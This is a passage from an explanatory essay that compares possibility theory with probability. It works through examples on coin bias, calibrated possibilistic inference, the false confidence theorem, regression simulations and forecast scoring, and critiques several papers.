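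In a small test of the same idea, four experienced radiologists diagnosed 24 films and stated their confidence. Their confidence in combinations of diagnoses fitted the minimum and differed significantly from the product. The data on "or" did not distinguish between the two theories. The radiologists also gave the same figures whether they were asked for a probability or a degree of possibility, which suggests that they did not treat the two as different.

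Judgments that fit the minimum are weaker evidence against probability than they seem, because the product rule holds only for independent claims. If one disease nearly always brings another, the probability of having both is close to that of the less likely one. People also sometimes judge "A and B" more probable than A alone (the "conjunction fallacy"), which possibility theory can't explain because Π(A and B) can never exceed Π(A).

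Da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste, in *Rationality in human nonmonotonic inference*, also test how people draw conclusions from rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly". They argue that classical logic and probability are too narrow as standards for everyday reasoning, where knowledge is imperfect. In *A psychological study of bipolarity in the possibilistic framework*, da Silva Neves and Raufaste (2005) sum up the earlier tests, which they had helped conduct, as confirming that possibility theory has strong descriptive power.

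Their own 2005 paper reinterprets a classic experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason rather than reporting a new one. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a secret rule and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was "any three increasing numbers", but many people guessed "increasing even numbers" and kept proposing triples that fitted their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. Wason took this as a bias towards confirmation.

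Da Silva Neves and Raufaste instead consider how each answer affects the guess. If a person proposes a triple that fits the guess, a "yes" gives it positive support and a "no" rules it out. If she proposes a triple that doesn't fit, a "yes" rules the guess out, but a "no" only fails to exclude it. They rank positive support as more certain than failure to exclude, and count the outcomes over the four ways in which a guess and the true rule can overlap. By this count, triples that fit the guess leave less uncertainty overall.

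The count assumes that all cases are equally likely. In Wason's experiment, every triple that fitted the popular guess also fitted the true rule, so a person who proposed only such triples could never discover that the guess was wrong. Proposing 3, 5, 7 would have shown the error at once. Da Silva Neves and Raufaste say experiments still have to establish whether people rank the kinds of evidence as the analysis assumes.

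## Where do statistical methods have to come back?

No single toss can refute the claim that a coin is fair, because a fair coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails, whereas one answer could refute a guess in Wason's game. The evidence about the coin is how often each side comes up, and ordinal degrees handle that kind of evidence badly.

### What an ordering leaves out

Suppose a coin is either fair or bent, and a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time. A head is fully compatible with a bent coin and compatible with a fair one to degree 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. A tail is fully compatible with a fair coin and compatible with a bent one to degree 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Combining these degrees by taking the minimum gives 0.83 for "fair" and 0.8 for "bent" once each side has come up, and later tosses change neither figure. Sixty heads in a hundred tosses therefore give the same result as forty. Multiplying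 the degrees instead, and rescaling so that the larger result is 1, gives 0.13 for "fair" and 1 for "bent" after sixty heads.

Base rates cause similar trouble. If the coin comes from a bag in which one coin in five is bent, the sixty heads make it 65% probable that this one is bent. If one in a thousand is bent, the probability is only 0.7%. A ranking that puts "bent" below "fair" fits both bags equally well. She could add more levels to the scale, but to place them she would need to work out how rare bent coins must be to outweigh the evidence from a hundred tosses, which is the calculation she was trying to avoid.

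Frequencies also cannot refute a mere ordering. The mechanic gave a bad starter degree 0.6. Suppose nine of the next ten cars with the same complaint have bad starters. If 0.6 was only a rank, she made no claim about how often starters fail, though she will probably want to change the ranking. If it was an upper bound on a probability, the chance of nine or more bad starters in ten was below 5%, and she has good reason to withdraw the number.

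### Two degrees for a fair coin

Now let the coin have any bias p, where p is the probability of heads. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the likelihood of p is highest at p = 0.6. Dividing by that maximum gives the relative likelihood

R(p) = p⁶⁰(1 − p)⁴⁰ / (0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰),

and R(0.5) = 0.13, as before.

The statistician Ryan Martin uses this number only to rank the possible biases. A second step asks how often a coin with bias p would do at least as badly by that ranking. A fair coin gets a relative likelihood of 0.13 or less when it lands heads at least 60 times or at most 40 times, which happens in 5.7% of all runs of 100 tosses. The calibrated degree of "fair" is therefore 0.057. In general, if y is the observed data and Y stands for the data that the process might have produced,

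π(θ) = P_θ(R(Y, θ) ≤ R(y, θ)),

where θ is any candidate value of the unknown quantity and P_θ is the probability when θ is the true value. Repeating this for every bias gives a possibility distribution with its peak of 1 at p = 0.6. Statisticians will recognize 0.057 as a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the coin is fair.

The second number is guaranteed to give the true value a degree of α or less at most a fraction α of the time. If the coin is fair, the degree for a fair coin is 0.057 or less only in the runs just described, which make up 5.7% of all runs. The fraction can be smaller than α because the number of heads moves in whole steps. With 59 heads the degree is 0.089, so a fair coin gets 0.08 or less in only 5.7% of runs. The biases with a degree above 0.05 form a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 0.50 to 0.69.

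The raw relative likelihood gives no such guarantee in general. In large samples, −2 ln R follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are unknown parameters, so one can work out how often the true value would receive a raw degree of 0.05 or less:

| Unknown parameters | How often the true value gets 0.05 or less |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 82% |

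The raw possibility degrees are needlessly cautious with one parameter, and with ten they nearly always reject the true values. The same chi-square distribution can be used as a shortcut for the calibration step. For the coin it gives 0.045 instead of 0.057, which is close but falls below the usual 5% threshold.

Calibration also removes an arbitrary choice of scale. Squaring every degree of a possibility distribution gives another possibility distribution with the same ranking, but would turn 0.13 into 0.018. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) concludes that the strength of possibilistic evidence is a free parameter unless the evidence comes from a genuine probability model of the data. The calibrated degree is the same for R and R², since any result from a coin that ranks at least as low by one also does so by the other.

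### From values to claims

The best value that violates "the coin favours heads" is p = 0.5, so this claim has necessity 1 − 0.057 = 0.943.

The guarantee carries over to claims because a true claim contains the true value, so its possibility is at least as high as that value's. A true claim therefore gets a possibility of α or less at most a fraction α of the time, and the same limit applies to a false claim getting a necessity of 1 − α or more. This holds even if someone picks the claim after seeing the data, because whenever any true claim has a low possibility, so does the true value.

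Probability distributions over the parameter cannot guarantee that every false claim will rarely get a high probability. *Possibilistic inferential models* bases its argument on the "false confidence theorem" of Balch, Martin and Ferson. The theorem says that if a method turns data into a smooth probability distribution over parameters, then for any threshold there are false claims that the method puts above it as often as you like. For example, if a coin is exactly fair, any smooth distribution gives a probability of 1 to the false claim that its bias is not exactly 0.5, whatever the tosses show. Martin concedes that such cases are trivial but argues that the problem also affects ordinary claims.

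A method that gives every value degree 1 satisfies the guarantee, so the range of values with high degrees must also shrink as fast as the data allow. Martin and Williams (2024) prove in *Asymptotic efficiency of inferential models and a possibilistic Bernstein–von Mises theorem* that this happens with likelihood-based rankings. Under standard conditions, the calibrated degrees approach a bell-shaped possibility curve whose spread matches the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate can have.

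The guarantee limits how often a true hypothesis gets a low degree of possibility. It does not give the probability that a hypothesis with a low degree is true, such as the probability that the coin is fair. If we take 1,000 coins from the bag with a single bent coin and toss each one 100 times, about 57 of the 999 fair coins will get a degree of 0.057 or less, so nearly every low degree in this experiment is a false alarm.

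Martin addresses this with a "partial prior", a possibility distribution over the candidates that records only what is known beforehand. The likelihood is multiplied by this partial prior before the candidates are ranked. If the partial prior is 1 for "fair" and 0.001 for "bent", the fair coin scores 0.13 and the bent coin 0.001, so the fair coin ranks first and gets degree 1.

### The regression simulations

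Martin and colleagues test these ideas on linear regression, which fits a straight line to measurements. The first simulation concerns the point where a line crosses zero. The true line has intercept 0.3 and slope 0.1, so it crosses at −3, and the false claim is that it crosses above −1. The researchers generated 1,000 data sets of 25 noisy points and ran a standard Bayesian analysis with a default prior on each. The analysis gave the false claim a probability above 0.6 in about 90% of the data sets. A calibrated method could give it a necessity of 0.6 or more in at most 40% of them.

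The geometry explains much of this. The crossing point is greater than −1 for three quarters of the directions in which the pair (intercept, slope) can lie from the origin. The 25 points are too noisy to locate the pair well, so most of the probability goes to the false claim because it covers more of those directions. A Bayesian can fairly reply that the default prior already favoured the claim and that an analyst who knew something about the line would have used another prior, but people choose default priors when they have no such knowledge.

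The second simulation tests how well the methods select which of three explanatory variables belong in the model. Martin and colleagues generated 10,000 data sets of 25 observations each. They gave a model with k variables a prior possibility of e⁻ᵏ and drew the true number of variables from the most spread-out probability distribution that satisfies this bound. As a result, about 63% of the true models contain no variables and 5% contain all three. For each data set, they computed a set of candidate models at every confidence level, using both the possibilistic method and a Bayesian analysis with the same prior on the number of variables.

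The possibilistic sets contained the true model at least as often as their stated confidence levels required, apart from a slight shortfall at high levels, which the researchers attributed to an approximation in their program. The Bayesian sets contained it much less often than stated at some levels. The Bayesian analysis also needed a prior for the size of each effect, and the researchers chose a very wide one, with a standard deviation ten times that of the noise. The true effects were 0.5, 1 and 5 times the noise. Such a wide prior makes it hard for the smallest effect to enter the model, which may explain much of the gap, and a prior closer to the true sizes would probably have done better. The comparison covered one small setting, with the three effect sizes fixed throughout.

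The choice of partial prior matters a great deal on real data. For 97 men with prostate cancer and eight clinical measurements, the 95% set contains 9 of the 256 possible models when the prior possibility is e⁻²ᵏ and 43 when it is e⁻¹·⁵ᵏ. The same three-variable model ranks first under both priors. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that they needed much trial and error on simulated data to find a prior that penalized large models enough, and that a user who tuned the prior this way would void the guarantee. The method also has to score every subset of the variables, and each extra variable doubles the number of subsets.

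### Does possibility turn into probability?

All of this leaves probability in charge of the tosses, and possibility in charge of the unknown bias. Jah proposes a different relationship in *The Geometry of Knowing*. There, possibility describes ignorance, and as evidence accumulates it contracts into a probability distribution that describes whatever chance remains. Jah offers a theorem to this effect, with four assumptions about a sequence of possibility distributions:

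1. The sets of states above each level are nested. (Every possibility distribution satisfies this.)
2. The largest gap between Π(A) and N(A), over all events A, shrinks to zero.
3. The degrees converge, on average over the states, to a probability density.
4. The degrees stay below some fixed function with a finite integral.

The conclusion is that the upper average of any bounded quantity, computed from the possibilities, converges to its ordinary average under that density.

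If possibility Π and necessity N are equal for every event, both can only take the values 0 and 1, so they can't represent the probabilities in between. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) nevertheless says that a probability measure plays the role of possibility and necessity simultaneously. The restriction follows because at least one of Π(A) and Π(not A) is always 1, and N(A) = 1 − Π(not A). Suppose Π = N for every event. If Π(A) = 1, then N(A) = 1, and so Π(not A) = 0. Otherwise Π(not A) = 1, and so N(A) = 0 and Π(A) = 0. A fair coin would need Π(heads) = N(heads) = 0.5, which forces Π(tails) to be 0.5 as well, so neither outcome would have the required possibility of 1.

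So the only limit a possibility distribution can reach is certainty about one state. Jah, by contrast, describes complete certainty as a theoretical ideal and says that practical inference reaches a limit with some chance left in it.

The largest gap always equals the degree of the second most possible state, so assumption 2 requires the degree of every state except one to fall to 0. On a finite list, this amounts to certainty about that one state. On a continuous scale, a curve that is close to 0 everywhere except at one point has almost no area under it, but assumption 3 requires an area of 1. Assumptions 2 and 3 therefore cannot both hold on a continuous scale, so the theorem never applies there.

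In Jah's worked example, a fixed quantity has the true value 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and three increasingly precise measurements narrow it down. After the third, every value from 0.26 to 0.36 has possibility 1, and possibility falls to 0 over a further 0.05 on each side. Jah's "width", the average gap between possibility and necessity over the whole scale, has dropped from 1 to 0.075, which Jah takes to confirm assumption 2. But "the value is above 0.31" still has possibility 1 and necessity 0, the maximum gap. Better measurements would shrink the range of fully possible values to the single point 0.3, as they should for a fixed quantity, but they would never produce a distribution of chances.

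Nor can the theorem support Jah's rule for switching a satellite tracker to probability.

*Elements of asymptotic theory with outer probability measures* (2019) derives a law of large numbers and a central limit theorem for possibility functions, in which something like the most possible value replaces the expected value. These results are limited to how knowledge of a parameter settles down.

### Chance from the start

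If chance can't be derived from possibility, the model has to include it from the start. Usually, a possibility distribution covers whatever is fixed but unknown, and a probability distribution covers the outcomes given each candidate value. *Redesigning the ensemble Kalman filter with a dedicated model of epistemic uncertainty* (2024) describes this approach for tracking. It treats the data as random but not the parameter that governs them, and it updates the possibility of each parameter value by multiplying it by the likelihood of the data and rescaling. DAPPr has the same structure, with possibilities over a network's class probabilities and probabilities over the labels.

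This arrangement can distinguish between the two coins, which a single possibility distribution could not. The table gives the range for the probability of heads on the next toss, treating the calibrated degrees as bounds on probabilities. The upper figure is the average of the upper ends of the confidence intervals at all levels, and the lower figure is the average of the lower ends.

| Coin | Most possible bias | Probability of heads next |
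|---|---|---|
| never tossed | every bias equally | 0 to 1 |
| 60 heads in 100 tosses | 0.6 | about 0.56 to 0.64 |
| 500,000 heads in a million | 0.5 | about 0.4996 to 0.5004 |

The width of the range represents epistemic uncertainty, which more tosses reduce, but they don't reduce the aleatory uncertainty represented by the 0.5 in the last row. Nong, Houssineau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties with possibility theory* that machine learning has trouble keeping the two apart because it usually represents both by probabilities.

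The ranges also give a gambler a lower bound on her average gain, which the ordinal criteria could not. If she pays 0.5 for each ticket worth 1 when the second coin lands heads, she can expect to gain at least 0.06 per toss, and the average is what matters over a thousand tosses. But the range applies only if she knows nothing about the coin except the tosses, so she should first ask where it came from. If it came from the bag with one bent coin in a thousand, the probability of heads is 0.5007, well outside the range.

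Knowledge about the coin's source can be included as a prior possibility. Suppose the mint guarantees its coins, and she gives "fair" degree 1 and every other bias 0.1. After 60 heads, the products are 0.13 for "fair" and 0.1 for a bias of 0.6, which rescale to 1 and 0.75. The highest product before rescaling, 0.13, measures how well the mint's guarantee agrees with the tosses, just as it measured how well the mechanic's beliefs agreed with her meter reading. Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025) point out in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* that the corresponding constant in Bayes' rule instead measures how well the model as a whole fits the data.

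### Scoring a possibilistic forecast

We can't observe the true bias of a coin, so we can test a method for estimating it only indirectly, by asking how the method would perform over many data sets. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is easier to check, because we can compare it with the weather that occurs.

The standard scores for forecasts don't apply directly to possibilities. The logarithmic score, for example, requires numbers that sum to 1. It is the "surprise" −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, proposes a way to convert possibilities to probabilities, as well as scores for possibilities themselves, using the five levels of thunderstorm risk that the US Storm Prediction Center issues, plus "none".

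Lawson drops the rule that some state must have degree 1. The gap between the highest degree and 1 then measures the forecaster's admitted ignorance. In one example, "slight" risk has degree 0.4, "enhanced" 0.6 and the other levels 0.2 or less, so the ignorance is 0.4. The table gives five numbers that describe how the forecast did under each of two possible outcomes.

| | If "enhanced" occurs | If "slight" occurs |
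|---|---|---|
| degree of what occurred, after dividing by the highest degree | 1 | 0.67 |
| average of these rescaled degrees over all six levels | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| first number minus the second | 0.625 | 0.29 |
| ignorance | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| necessity of what occurred, after rescaling | 0.33 | 0 |

These numbers are useful for diagnosis. If the first and second are both high, the forecaster is right only because she rules out very little. Without the rule that at least one outcome must have degree 1, possibility and necessity stop working as bounds on probability. In another of Lawson's examples, "marginal" and "slight" have degree 0.5 each, "none" has 0.3 and the rest have 0. "Marginal or slight" then has possibility 0.5 and necessity 0.7, and no probability can be both at most 0.5 and at least 0.7. Lawson therefore computes necessity only after rescaling the degrees.

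The conversion to probabilities is less convincing. It sets aside 0.4 for "unsure" and shares out the remaining 0.6 in proportion to the degrees, which gives "enhanced" a probability of 0.6 × 0.6/1.35 = 0.27. If "enhanced" occurs, the surprise is 1.91 bits. A forecast based only on how common this level is (6%) would have scored 4.06 bits, so the forecast gained 2.15 bits. But if the forecaster had divided her degrees by 0.6 and claimed no ignorance, the surprise would have been only 1.17 bits, and it would have been lower by the same 0.74 bits whichever level had occurred. Admitting ignorance therefore never improves the score. A score is "proper" if forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, and this one is not proper for the degree of ignorance, which is the number Lawson wants people to report.

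Someone who reads the degrees as bounds can use a simpler check and count, over many days, how often the level that occurred had received a degree of 0.2 or less. If this happens on clearly more than 20% of days, the degrees are too low. A forecaster who gives every level degree 1 would always pass, so the check must be paired with a measure of spread, such as the second number in the table. These are Martin's two demands, applied where the true level is eventually observed.

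### A prior over the bias

A Bayesian can object that none of this needs possibility theory, because a probability distribution over the bias also distinguishes an untried coin from a well-tested one. If every bias is equally probable at first, the 60 heads give a probability of 0.598 for heads on the next toss and about 0.98 that the coin favours heads. Anyone can use these single numbers to calculate an expected utility.

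The cost is the choice of prior, which can matter more than the data:

| Prior | Probability that the coin is fair, after 60 heads in 100 |
|---|---|
| every bias equally probable | 0 |
| half on "exactly fair", half spread evenly over all biases | 0.52 |
| bag with one coin in five bent to 60% | 0.35 |
| bag with one coin in a thousand bent to 60% | 0.99 |

Under the second prior, the sixty heads slightly strengthen the case for a fair coin, because 60 heads is even less probable under most of the alternative biases. The calibrated degree is 0.057 in all four rows. This helps someone who doesn't know which row she is in, but it is a serious defect for someone who knows the prior because she has counted the coins in the bag. Martin and colleagues accept that if a single prior is correct, Bayesian inference with it is reliable in every relevant sense.

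A probability prior also has to sum to 1, so it cannot be spread evenly over an infinite line, whereas a possibility distribution can assign 1 to every point on the line. Singh and colleagues note that, for this reason, many of the penalties engineers add when training a model convert directly into possibility distributions, even where they would not give a proper probability distribution.

In many textbook problems, possibilistic and Bayesian methods give similar answers. Martin's *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) approximates the possibilistic result by a probability distribution and finds that this distribution agrees with the default-prior Bayesian answer in "invariant" models, which keep their form when one shifts or rescales the data. The standard example is estimating the mean of measurements that follow a bell curve. The two answers differ mostly when samples are small or when a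 claim concerns a combination of parameters, such as the point where a fitted line crosses zero.

Bayesians and other probabilists can also calibrate. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2025) considers systems that output a mixture of label distributions for each input, which amounts to a distribution over a coin's possible biases. It shows how to measure and achieve calibration for such systems, using several independent labels for the same input. Labels from twenty people for the same blurred photograph are like twenty tosses of the same coin. A single label per photograph can't distinguish a system that has detected that the picture is ambiguous from one that can't identify what it shows, when both make the same prediction.
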